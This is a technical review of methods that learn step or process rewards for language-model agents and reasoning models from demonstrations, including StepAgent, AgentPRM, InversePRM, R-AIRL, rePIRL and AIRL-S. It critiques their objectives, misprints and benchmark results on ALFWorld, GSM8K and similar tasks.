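*From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) cuts each expert trajectory after every action. At each step, the learner reads the expert's history so far and writes the next action itself. The learner's action and the expert's action form a training pair, so a seven-command demonstration of heating a mug gives seven pairs. At the third step, for example, the agent is at the shelf, holding the mug. The expert went to the microwave, but the learner might write "go to cabinet 1".

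The game never carries out the learner's command. The fourth exercise starts at the microwave because the expert went there. The learner can therefore write the actions for all exercises in parallel, without waiting for the game's output. The 3,321 ALFWorld demonstrations average about ten turns each, so one pass produces roughly 33,500 pairs. The method also works on Mind2Web, a benchmark made of recorded web pages, where a full rollout is impossible. But the learner never practises in the states its own mistakes would lead to, such as standing at the cabinet with a cold mug.

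Deng and colleagues train on these pairs in two ways. The first, *StepAgent-Inverse*, follows GAIL. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell the expert's action from the learner's, and PPO then trains the learner to maximise the one-step reward $\log D$. The printed objective averages both of its terms over the learner's steps, which is presumably a misprint, because the best $D$ would then be 0.5 everywhere regardless of the expert. Every exercise lasts exactly one action, so the reward can't favour short episodes, as it would in a full game because $\log D$ is never positive.

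*StepAgent-Implicit* has no discriminator. It uses the DPO loss, with the expert's action $a^*$ as the better response and the learner's action $a$ as the worse one:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^* \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^* \mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the learner, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy. The loss applies SPIN's comparison to one step instead of a whole response. If the learner writes exactly what the expert wrote, the two terms cancel and the pair has no effect.

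Because expert and learner act in the same states, the frequency of each state cancels out of the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi_E(a \mid s) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

This removes one weakness of GAIL's signal, which mixes differences in actions with differences in how often the expert and the learner visit the state. But it also leaves $D$ with no training data from states that only the learner reaches.

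Deng and colleagues argue that training brings the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's. This would follow if the learner chose actions exactly as the expert does in every state the expert can reach, because the learner would then never leave those states. A learner with a small remaining error can leave them. StepAgent compares actions in the expert's states, so the quadratic worst case that Swamy and colleagues give for behavioural cloning also applies to it.

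### Small gains on seven benchmarks

Deng and colleagues started from models they had already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The next table gives their scores for Llama-3-8B on four of the seven benchmarks. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ScienceWorld is a text game about school science experiments, and HotpotQA is a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. ETO is an earlier method in which the learner attempts whole tasks and is then trained with DPO on pairs of a failed attempt and a better one.

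| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.8 | 62.6 | 54.5 | 33.0 |
| PPO on the outcome reward | 67.9 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 33.2 |
| SPIN | 71.9 | 65.4 | 60.3 | 34.8 |
| ETO | 73.4 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 35.2 |
| StepAgent-Implicit | 75.5 | 67.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| StepAgent-Inverse | 76.1 | 67.6 | 64.1 | 37.8 |

On ALFWorld, StepAgent-Inverse leads ETO by 2.7 points, or about four of the 134 test games. Deng and colleagues give no error estimates, so that result alone means little. Scores such as 67.8% and 73.4% don't correspond to a whole number of 134 games, so they may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs. The consistency of the results is more convincing, since both versions of StepAgent beat ETO on all seven benchmarks and did so again with Mistral-7B as the base model.

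StepAgent takes negatives at expert states and labels individual steps, whereas ETO takes them from full rollouts and gives each attempt one label. The comparison with ETO therefore doesn't show that expert states are a better source of negatives, since finer labels could improve results even if the choice of states were worse.

Deng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of step rewards by training StepAgent-Inverse on the outcome reward alone. But the scores they list for this version are identical to ETO's on all seven benchmarks, and the drops they quote in the text don't match their table. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is not evidence for or against step rewards. Deng and colleagues also report that using step and outcome rewards together raised the WebShop score from 67.6 to 68.0 and the ALFWorld score only from 76.1 to 76.2.

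The two versions of StepAgent never differ by more than 0.7 points. The version with a discriminator is slightly ahead on the four web, household and science benchmarks, and the DPO version is ahead on most of the question-answering ones. It therefore seems that most of the benefit comes from the pairs and that a separately trained reward adds little.

Both versions eventually got worse with more training. Over nine rounds on WebShop, the DPO version peaked after the third and the discriminator version after the seventh. Deng and colleagues suggest that, as the learner improves, its actions no longer contrast clearly with the expert's. In theory that should only flatten the reward and stop progress, so the decline suggests that the learner was still changing in response to differences that don't matter for the task.

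In the household game, a mug might be in either of two drawers, so opening the left one first is as sensible as opening the right one. But if the expert opened the right drawer and the learner opened the left, StepAgent labels the learner's action as worse. As the learner improves, a larger share of its negatives are actions as good as the expert's. Xu and Denil had encountered the same problem with robots and treated the learner's steps as unlabelled. Without such a correction, someone has to decide when to stop training, in practice by measuring success on validation tasks.

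Scores on WebShop and HotpotQA rose as Deng and colleagues increased the number of learner actions per expert state from one to three, but more actions brought no further gain.

### AgentPRM: Q-values from repeated attempts

Choudhury developed two methods that share most of their machinery. The simpler one, AgentPRM, uses outcome rewards and no demonstrations, and provides the main comparison for InversePRM. (It is not the method of the same name by Xi and colleagues.) Each round has three stages:

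1. The current policy attempts each training task several times. For every action it took in every state, the program averages the returns of all the rollouts that passed through that state and action.
2. A PRM learns to predict these averages.
3. The policy trains to choose actions that the PRM scores highly, while staying close to the previous round's policy.

Averaging returns over sampled rollouts is called Monte Carlo estimation. If $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of rollouts that took action $a$ in state $s$, the target is

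$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\mathcal{G}(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

where $t$ is the step at which the rollout took that action. If five rollouts head for the microwave from the same state and four of them succeed, the target with $\gamma = 1$ is 0.8. Because the state includes the whole history, rollouts of the same task soon stop sharing states. Many actions then have a single rollout behind them, and their target is just that attempt's result. The PRM has to smooth out this noise by generalising across similar situations.

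The PRM's output $Q(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1. It trains on a cross-entropy loss that accepts fractions as labels:

$$-\hat Q \log Q(s,a) - (1 - \hat Q) \log\big(1 - Q(s,a)\big)$$

In the third stage, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $\pi_{i-1}$ is the previous policy. As in SPIN, the exact solution multiplies each old probability by an exponential, here $e^{Q/\beta}$, and rescales. In the earlier cold-mug example, the microwave had a probability of 60% and a Q-value of 0.8, against 0.5 for the cabinet. With $\beta = 1$ the probability of the microwave rises to 67%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to 97%. The penalty is there because the PRM has seen only the previous policy's rollouts and becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from them.

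Choudhury approximates this solution with an online version of DPO. The policy writes two responses to a stored state, the PRM ranks them, and DPO makes the higher-ranked one more likely. The game doesn't run during this stage, because a Q-value already accounts for what is likely to happen later.

Choudhury used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for both the policy and the PRM. The policy's success rate on ALFWorld games in unfamiliar rooms rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. The final policy reached 91.0% when it wrote 16 responses at each turn and used the one with the highest PRM score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, reached 76.1% with the same instructions and no further training. Choudhury retrained the PRM in every round because training too long against one PRM can lower the success rate.

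### InversePRM: a discriminator built from Q-values

AgentPRM needs a program that recognises a finished task. InversePRM replaces the outcome reward with expert demonstrations. Its network outputs a Q-value, as before, but that value is now part of a discriminator:

$$D(s,a,s',a') = \sigma\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the one-step reward that $Q$ implies, by the identity that IQ-Learn also uses. With ideal training, this difference becomes the log of the ratio of a transition's frequency in the expert's data to its frequency in the learner's, which is the logit of GAIL's discriminator. $Q$ is then the expected sum of these logits from this step on under the current policy. InversePRM's Q-values are therefore not success rates and need not lie between 0 and 1.

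Each round again has three stages:

1. The current policy plays the training games. Its transitions join a pool that already holds the rollouts of all earlier policies. For every transition in the pool and in the demonstrations, the current policy then chooses a new next action $a'$ in the state $s'$.
2. The network trains as a classifier, with expert transitions labelled 1 and transitions from the pool labelled 0.
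3. The policy trains against the resulting Q-values exactly as in AgentPRM.

After the last round, Choudhury keeps the policy with the highest success rate on validation tasks. This selection still requires checking outcomes, even though the policy never trains on those checks.

Relabelling the next actions with the current policy keeps the Q-values consistent with that policy. An old policy that produced a pooled transition might have followed it with a mistake the learner no longer makes, and a demonstration continues with the expert's action, which the learner might not match. Using the same policy for every $a'$ also prevents the classifier from using the next action to distinguish the expert from the learner.

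The relabelling has a further consequence, which becomes visible when the differences are added up along one demonstration. With $\gamma = 1$ and a value of 0 after the last step,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q(s_t,a^*_t) - Q(s_{t+1},a'_{t+1})\big] = Q(s_0,a^*_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big[Q(s_t,a^*_t) - Q(s_t,a'_t)\big]$$

Each bracket on the right compares the expert's action with the learner's action in the same expert state, as StepAgent does. The actual loss differs from this sum because the sigmoid gives the steps different weights, but it raises and lowers the same values. InversePRM therefore contains a form of StepAgent's comparison and adds the states the learner reached itself.

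Choudhury pools the rollouts so that the reward separates the expert from every past learner, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. However, he ran InversePRM for only two rounds. The pool contained only the starting policy in the first round and two policies in the second, so the experiment hardly tests whether pooling helps.

### One update by hand, and a misprinted sign

Write $\Delta$ for the difference $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$. Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier with two labels, is

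$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\left[\log\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\right]$$

In Choudhury's paper, the second term has a plus sign instead, in both the text and the algorithm. A small example shows why the sign matters.

Suppose the agent is at the shelf with a cold mug and $\gamma = 1$. The expert goes to the microwave, an action with a current value of 0.8. At the microwave, the learner would go to the cabinet without heating the mug, an action with a value of 0.3. In a rollout, the learner went straight from the shelf to the cabinet, an action with a value of 0.2. At the cabinet, the current policy would turn back to the microwave, an action with a value of 0.6. The table shows one gradient step on the correct loss, with each value treated as a separate number and a step size of 0.1.

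| | Expert transition | Learner transition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the action taken, $Q(s,a)$ | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Value of the policy's next action, $Q(s',a')$ | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Difference $\Delta$ | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| $D = \sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Loss | $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$ | $-\log 0.60 = 0.51$ |
| Derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ | −0.38 | 0.40 |
| $Q(s,a)$ after the step | 0.84 | 0.16 |
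| $Q(s',a')$ after the step | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| $D$ after the step | 0.64 | 0.38 |

On the expert's transition, the value of going to the microwave rises and the value of leaving without heating the mug falls. On the learner's transition, the value of taking a cold mug to the cabinet falls and the value of turning back rises. All four changes are in the right direction, but StepAgent could produce only the first three from its pairs, because it has no data from a learner standing at the cabinet with a cold mug.

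Turning back is itself a learner step, so its own transition pulls its value down, against the push in its favour. Its final value depends mostly on what follows. If the agent then heats the mug and carries on as the expert would, later values are high, which makes the value of turning back high too. The agent never returns exactly to an expert state, because its history now includes the detour, so the network has to generalise from a similar situation in the demonstrations.

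With the printed plus sign, the learner's term becomes −0.51 instead of 0.51. One step of the same size then raises the learner's $D$ from 0.40 to 0.42, when it should fall. Further training would keep raising it, since $\log(1-D)$ falls without limit as $D$ approaches 1, until the classifier treated every step as expert. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because Choudhury writes that differences should decrease along the learner's trajectories, and the method would hardly have worked with a plus. An implementation should therefore use the minus sign and be checked against the code he released. Hugging Face's *RL LLM AGENT* page, which hosts the trained models, lists a 3-billion-parameter ALFWorld reward model with "iqlearn" in its name. This confirms that the method is related to IQ-Learn but doesn't show which sign is correct.

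The formula also leaves the last step undefined, since there is no next action once the game has ended. The choice of final value matters when $\gamma = 1$, because unless that value is fixed, adding the same number to every Q-value leaves all the differences unchanged.

### From 65% to 87% on ALFWorld

The expert in Choudhury's experiment was itself a language model. It was LEAP, an agent based on Llama-3-8B that he and Paloma Sodhi had trained earlier with feedback from GPT-4o, which had access to information hidden from the agent. He sampled 10,000 demonstrations from it, about three for each of the 3,257 training games, and kept the pool of learner rollouts at 10,000 as well. The next table gives success rates in percent. (Choudhury gives the number of test games as 134 in one place and 136 in another, but the percentages fit 134.)

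| Policy | All 134 games | Heat an object (23) | Place two objects (17) | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9 | 69.6 | 35.3 | 14.9 |
| SFT on the demonstrations | 63.4 | 69.6 | 29.4 | 13.9 |
| AgentPRM, one round | 73.9 | 73.9 | 58.8 | 14.0 |
| AgentPRM, two rounds | 85.8 | 91.3 | 58.8 | 12.6 |
| InversePRM, one round | 82.8 | 73.9 | 35.3 | 13.1 |
| InversePRM, two rounds | 86.6 | 91.3 | 64.7 | 12.5 |
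| Expert | 91.0 | 91.3 | 94.1 | 11.9 |

InversePRM solved 31 more games than SFT on the same demonstrations, far more than luck in the test games could explain. Choudhury attributes the gap to recovery, because InversePRM's learner has played from states off the expert's path. This explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't measure recovery. StepAgent gained eight points over SFT on the same benchmark without using any states the learner reached through its own actions, so part of InversePRM's larger gain may come from comparing the learner's actions with the expert's in states the expert visited.

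InversePRM remained weak on two-object games. Its first round brought no improvement on them, and after the second the learner solved 11 of the 17, while the expert solved 16. These are probably among the longest tasks, since the agent has to find and place two objects, and a good step reward should help most on them.

After one round, InversePRM led AgentPRM by 12 games, a little under two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. After two rounds it led by one game, and AgentPRM's third round, at 88.1%, passed InversePRM's best result. On this evidence, the demonstrations made learning faster but did not raise the level of performance reached.

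Choudhury presents the faster start as a gain in sample efficiency, because AgentPRM had 70,000 rollouts. But when he describes AgentPRM's training, he gives 10,000 rollouts per round, and he reports the same success rates with both figures, so the size of the saving is uncertain. InversePRM also needed the 10,000 demonstrations from a larger model that had already learned to play the game well.

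Another of his experiments suggests a different explanation for the faster start. He repeated AgentPRM's first round with the same starting policy and PRM, changing only the states in which the policy trained, so that half came from the expert's games. The success rate peaked at 82% instead of 73.9%, almost exactly what InversePRM achieved in one round. Adding a short instruction to try out strategies, which he removed from the prompts the policy trained on, produced 84%. AgentPRM's first round evidently lacked good experience, and there were simpler ways to provide it than a new reward.

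InversePRM may have benefited in this way, depending on the states in which its policy trained. The algorithm draws these states from the latest rollouts, but the corresponding formula in the text uses a dataset that Choudhury doesn't define for this method. If the policy also trained in expert states, some of the 82.8% may be due to them and not to the learned Q-values.

The Q-values did help at test time. When the agent used the first round's PRM to choose the best of up to 32 responses at each turn, the starting policy improved from 64.9% to 69.0% and the first trained policy from 82.8% to 88.0%. The gain was slightly larger for the trained policy, although the PRM had been trained on the starting policy's rollouts. Choudhury concludes that a better policy matters more than sampling more responses.

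These results all come from one text game, apparently with one training run per method. The expert and the learner are both Llama models that write reasoning followed by a command, so the experiment hardly tests whether a discriminator would tell them apart by their wording instead of their decisions. Deng and colleagues face that risk on their question-answering tasks, where GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for much smaller Llama and Mistral models, but they don't examine what their discriminator learned.

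### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

StepAgent reaches 76.1% on ALFWorld and InversePRM reaches 86.6%. The two experiments differ in their source of negatives and in almost everything else, so the gap doesn't show that full rollouts are the better source.

| | StepAgent-Inverse | InversePRM |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives | One learner action in each expert state | Whole rollouts, pooled over all past learners |
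| Signal for the policy | One-step reward, $\log D$ | Q-value |
| States in which the policy trains | Expert's | Learner's latest rollouts, according to the algorithm |
| Policy update | PPO | Online DPO |
| Base model | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| ALFWorld demonstrations | 3,321 | 10,000 |
| SFT success rate | 67.8% | 63.4% |
| Final success rate | 76.1% | 86.6% |

A fair test would start both arms from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and use the same demonstrations, discriminator, reward formula and policy update, so that only the negatives differ. Both arms should have equal numbers of negative *transitions*, because equal numbers of trajectories would favour rollouts. On the test games, the starting policy took 14.9 actions on average and the expert 11.9, so 10,000 rollouts would contain about a quarter more steps than 10,000 demonstrations. Both arms should also refresh their negatives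 equally often and follow the same rule for keeping old ones.

InversePRM's loss can't use StepAgent's negatives as they are, because it needs the state that follows each action and StepAgent never executes the action. In a text game, the researchers can easily fix this by replaying the expert's commands up to the chosen state, letting the learner take one action and recording the game's reply. Or they can give both arms a discriminator that takes only the state and the action as input.

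Choudhury's result with expert states suggests varying the policy's training states separately from the source of the discriminator's negative examples. The negatives can come from expert states or rollouts, and the policy can train in expert states or its own, which gives four combinations. If rollouts help only when the policy also trains in its own states, the benefit comes from practice in those states rather than from better data for the discriminator. The amount of game play should be reported alongside the success rates, since StepAgent's main attraction is that it avoids playing the games.

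The two kinds of negatives should differ most after a mistake, so success from the normal starting position is unlikely to be the most informative measure. The researchers could also start some games just after a mistake, with a cold mug already at the cabinet, and count how often each learner recovers. The lunar-landing experiment by Reddy and colleagues showed how much the choice of start can matter. ALFWorld's 134 test games are also too few to detect a small difference between methods. Telling an 80% success rate from an 85% one at two standard errors takes nearly 500 games per method, before allowing for differences between training runs.

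## 2025 and 2026: process rewards for reasoning models

A *reasoning trace* is the working that a language model writes before its final answer. Demonstrations of reasoning usually end in an answer, and for maths or multiple-choice questions a short program can check whether the learner reached the same one. Researchers can therefore label a trace by whether its answer is right instead of by whether it came from the expert or the learner. R-AIRL, rePIRL and AIRL-S, three methods from 2025 and 2026, do this in different ways.

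### Expert-or-learner labels on reasoning traces

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, used the same labels as GAIL to train a language model to separate demonstrations from the learner's own traces. This discriminator outputs one logit per token, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is the token's reward. A token's advantage is the discounted sum of the normalised rewards from that token to the end of the trace. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose during training but could still fall short of supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

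The revised version, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls the method R-AIRL and now labels a learner's trace as a positive example if its final answer agrees with the expert's. It also adds negative examples made by inserting errors into demonstrations. The next table shows the effect for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. Accuracy is the share of test problems that the trained learner solves in one attempt. AUROC is the probability that the reward ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one, so random guessing gives 50%.

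| Labels for the discriminator | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Expert or learner | 31 | 62 |
| Answer agreement | 56 | 77 |
| Answer agreement, with altered numbers | 58 | 78 |
| Answer agreement, with swapped numbers | 56 | 84 |
| Answer agreement, with flipped operators | 56 | 85 |

With expert-or-learner labels, the reward was only slightly better than chance at telling right traces from wrong ones. The answer labels alone raised accuracy by 25 points. The planted errors then improved the ranking but hardly changed accuracy. These results come from one small model on one dataset, but the 25-point gain is far larger than the margin of error of about two points.

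Fanconi and colleagues also found that the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 using the old labels to 0.47 using answer agreement and 0.54 using all the planted errors. Its correlation with formatting cues fell from 0.28 to 0.11 once they included the planted errors. The discriminator had evidently been using the expert's layout as a shortcut, much as the robot discriminator used the irrelevant blocks.

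### Three ways to let the answer set the label

Under the old labels, a correct solution counts as a negative example whenever the learner wrote it. Xu and Denil corrected for this in robots by guessing the success rate, which is unnecessary when the answer can be checked. The table shows how each method labels the four kinds of trace.

| Trace | Fanconi and colleagues, 2025 version | R-AIRL | rePIRL | AIRL-S |
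|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | Positive | Positive | Positive | Not used in the experiments |
| Learner's trace, right answer | Negative | Positive | Positive | Negative when new, positive once stored |
| Learner's trace, wrong answer | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Demonstration with a planted error | Optional negative | Negative | Not used | Not used |

**R-AIRL** trains its discriminator on these labels with the same objective as GAIL. The positive and negative examples both include traces in the expert's wording and traces in the learner's, so the discriminator can no longer separate them by wording alone. For GSM8K, a program adds the errors by flipping an operator, changing a number or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For the other two datasets, MMLU-Pro and MedReason, ChatGPT writes a plausible argument for each wrong option. MMLU-Pro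 has exam questions with up to ten options, and MedReason has medical exam questions with reasoning written by a language model.

The reward is still the logit, given at three granularities. The *dense* version rewards every token, the *interval* version rewards blocks of 15 tokens, and the *sparse* version gives the fewest rewards. The learner trains with GRPO on eight traces per question, and every token in a trace gets the same advantage. The discriminator gets three updates for each learner update, using examples from the 50 most recent batches.

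**rePIRL**, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, adapts guided cost learning to text. A reward network scores each token, and $r(\tau)$ is the total for trace $\tau$. The network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[r(\tau)\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\pi(\tau)}\right]$$

where the second term is the importance-sampling estimate of $\log Z$. Wu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to training a classifier, by the argument that Finn and colleagues had used in 2016. In the actual loss they average the token rewards instead of adding them, to make reward hacking harder.

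The expert data is four solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 coding problems. The learner's own correct solutions are added to this data, and only its failed solutions enter the second term. The learner trains with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each trace's reward with the average for the other traces on the same problem. That reward is the outcome reward plus the process reward, which is multiplied by 0.05 for one model and 0.1 for the other.

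Importance weights can be extremely uneven on long traces. Suppose two failed traces have equal rewards and 1,000 tokens each, with average log-probabilities of −0.10 and −0.12 per token. Their totals are −100 and −120, so the less likely trace gets about 485 million ($e^{20}$) times the weight of the other. After rescaling, almost the whole negative term can depend on one trace in the batch. Wu and colleagues still got better results with the weights than with a version that made more policy updates instead.

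**AIRL-S**, by Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, uses AIRL's discriminator with a whole reasoning step as the action. For question $q$ and steps $C_1, C_2, \dots$ it is

$$D = \frac{e^{f(q,\, C_{\le i})}}{e^{f(q,\, C_{\le i})} + \pi(C_i \mid q, C_{<i})}$$

and the reward for a step is again the logit. The method allows traces from elsewhere as positive examples, but in the experiments they are the learner's own correct traces, kept in a buffer. Its new traces are the negatives, whether right or wrong. The learner maximises an equal mixture of the step rewards and a GRPO objective on the outcome reward.

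Bayes' rule shows what such a discriminator can learn. Suppose the buffer holds only correct traces from the current learner, with each question as common there as among the new traces. A partial solution that often leads to the right answer is then over-represented in the buffer, and the ideal reward for its latest step is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid q, C_{\le i})}{P(\text{correct} \mid q)}$$

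If the learner solves a question half the time, a step that raises its chance of success to 80% scores $\log 1.6 = 0.47$, and a mistake that lowers it to 10% scores $\log 0.2 = -1.61$. These scores are values on a logarithmic scale, not one-step rewards. They contain only information about which of the learner's traces succeeded, and Choudhury's AgentPRM gets the same information by averaging outcomes. The real buffer also holds older traces, so the formula is only approximate.

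### How much still comes from demonstrations

The AIRL-S experiments use no outside expert. Their results show that outcome labels can produce a useful step scorer, but not that a model can learn a reward from someone else's behaviour. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score across eight maths, science and code benchmarks from 48.9 to 57.5.

Jin and colleagues also compared AIRL-S with PRIME in the same set-up. PRIME likewise learns token rewards from outcome labels. AIRL-S averaged 55.3 on three maths benchmarks and PRIME averaged 50.2, but about two-thirds of that gap comes from three extra problems on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. The most important comparison is with GRPO trained on the outcome reward alone. There, they show better training and validation curves for AIRL-S but give no benchmark scores.

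Fanconi and colleagues classify R-AIRL as learning only from expert demonstrations, which is accurate in that it needs no other training data. But a program that compares the learner's final answer with the expert's is an outcome verifier, as reliable as the expert's answers, so anyone who can produce R-AIRL's labels could also train directly on the outcome reward. In the experiments, training on the outcome reward gave higher accuracy than the best version of R-AIRL in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 1.2 to 5.2 points.

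For both R-AIRL and the baselines, Fanconi and colleagues also saved the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation questions, so choosing when to stop training depended on correct answers too.

rePIRL uses the outcome twice, once to sort the learner's traces and once in the learner's reward. Without the sorting, its maths average fell from 33.5 to 31.7, exactly the average of training on the outcome reward alone. The Claude demonstrations by themselves therefore added nothing to the average on top of the outcome reward. Replacing Claude with DeepSeek-R1 as the expert gave similar results. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on an expensive expert, but it is also what one would see if the expert mattered little.

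Neither the R-AIRL nor the rePIRL ablations keep the answer labels while removing the demonstrations, which would settle the question. Demonstrations would be most valuable where nobody can check an answer automatically, such as for an essay or a long research plan, but answer labels are not available there.

### R-AIRL against fine-tuning

The table gives R-AIRL's accuracy in one attempt, in percent.

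| Dataset | Model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
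| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats fine-tuning in seven of the nine rows. The sparse version alone also beats it in seven, and the dense version in only four. The three GSM8K gains are large, but the other four are within or close to the margins of error, which are about two points either way and don't include differences between training runs.

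Sparse rewards are the best of the three granularities in six rows of this table. A second table in the same paper gives slightly lower dense scores for MedReason. With those scores, sparse rewards are the best in seven rows.

Fine-tuning may also be a weak baseline on GSM8K. The models had already been tuned to follow instructions, and imitating short human solutions can make such a model worse. In the rePIRL experiments, behavioural cloning on Claude's solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's maths average from 28.4 to 20.6. Fanconi and colleagues' comparison omits the models' scores before training, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning lowered them too.

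The learned reward is also useful after training. When Fanconi and colleagues drew 16 traces per question and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the failed dense run on GSM8K, but its accuracy of 55.7% was still below what the fine-tuned model achieved in one attempt. The best run, with sparse rewards on Qwen3-4B, gained 2.5 points and reached 93.0%.

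Majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model, beat selection by reward in 13 of 18 settings with 16 samples from the fine-tuned models. Weighting each vote by its reward beat plain voting in 15 of the 18, though often by less than a point. The reward alone is most useful when there are only two or three samples, too few for a meaningful vote. Interval rewards learned with Llama and Qwen3 also improved selection among Qwen2.5's samples in all 18 combinations of datasets, so these rewards can also help a model other than the one they were trained with.

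### Why dense rewards find errors but train poorly

To test whether the reward can be used to locate errors, Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K traces, changed one number or operator in each to a wrong one, and left the final answer unchanged. They looked for the largest fall in reward from one token to the next. The table shows how often this fall was close to the planted error, with the rate expected by chance in brackets.

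| Reward model | Dense, within 1 token | Dense, within 7 tokens | Interval, within 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The interval version has the highest figure, 86.1%, but its blocks are so long that chance alone gives 56%. The dense version is further above chance for every model. All these rewards were trained on negatives with the same kinds of planted error, so the test is easier than finding a learner's natural mistakes. For natural mistakes, the paper shows only individual examples, in which the reward drops sharply at the first wrong step.

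On Qwen2.5-7B, dense rewards located planted errors far more often than chance, yet the learner trained on them solved only 38.4% of GSM8K. One reason is that training requires comparing different traces, while finding an error requires comparing tokens within one trace. Suppose a wrong trace has 100 tokens. The first 80 are sound and get a reward of 1 each, and the last 20, from the error onward, get −1 each. A correct but unusual trace gets 0.5 on every token. The reward marks the error perfectly, but the wrong trace averages 0.6 and the correct one 0.5. A reward based only on the end of each trace would rank them correctly. When selecting among samples, Fanconi and colleagues give later tokens more weight, which helps in cases like this.

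The policy update also discards the dense reward's information about where errors occur. Every token in a trace gets the same advantage, so the correct steps before an error are penalised as much as the error itself. The learner therefore gets the noise from many token scores but no signal about which token was wrong.

A learner changes in response to the reward, unlike the fixed traces in a localisation test. In Fanconi and colleagues' training runs, the learned reward sometimes rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, without any lasting gain in correct answers. Either sign would look like successful imitation to someone who didn't check the answers. These failures were more common with denser rewards, and Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to token-level supervision, which amplifies the discriminator's mistakes.

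Dense rewards came within a point of sparse ones for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, so the failure is not inevitable. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the dense reward ranked whole traces slightly better than the sparse one, with an AUROC of 71.4% against 69.9%. But its calibration error, the average gap between the confidence its scores imply and the actual share of correct answers, was 45.2%, against 8.3% for the sparse reward.

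### A small process reward beside the outcome reward

rePIRL avoids much of this risk by giving the process reward a small weight. With a weight of 0.05, a difference of 1 in the process reward changes the total by 0.05, while a right answer adds 1. The process reward therefore mainly ranks traces with the same outcome. It matters most when every attempt at a problem fails, because the outcome reward then gives no signal.

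The table shows average scores on five maths and two coding benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Cloning, then RLOO on the outcome | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
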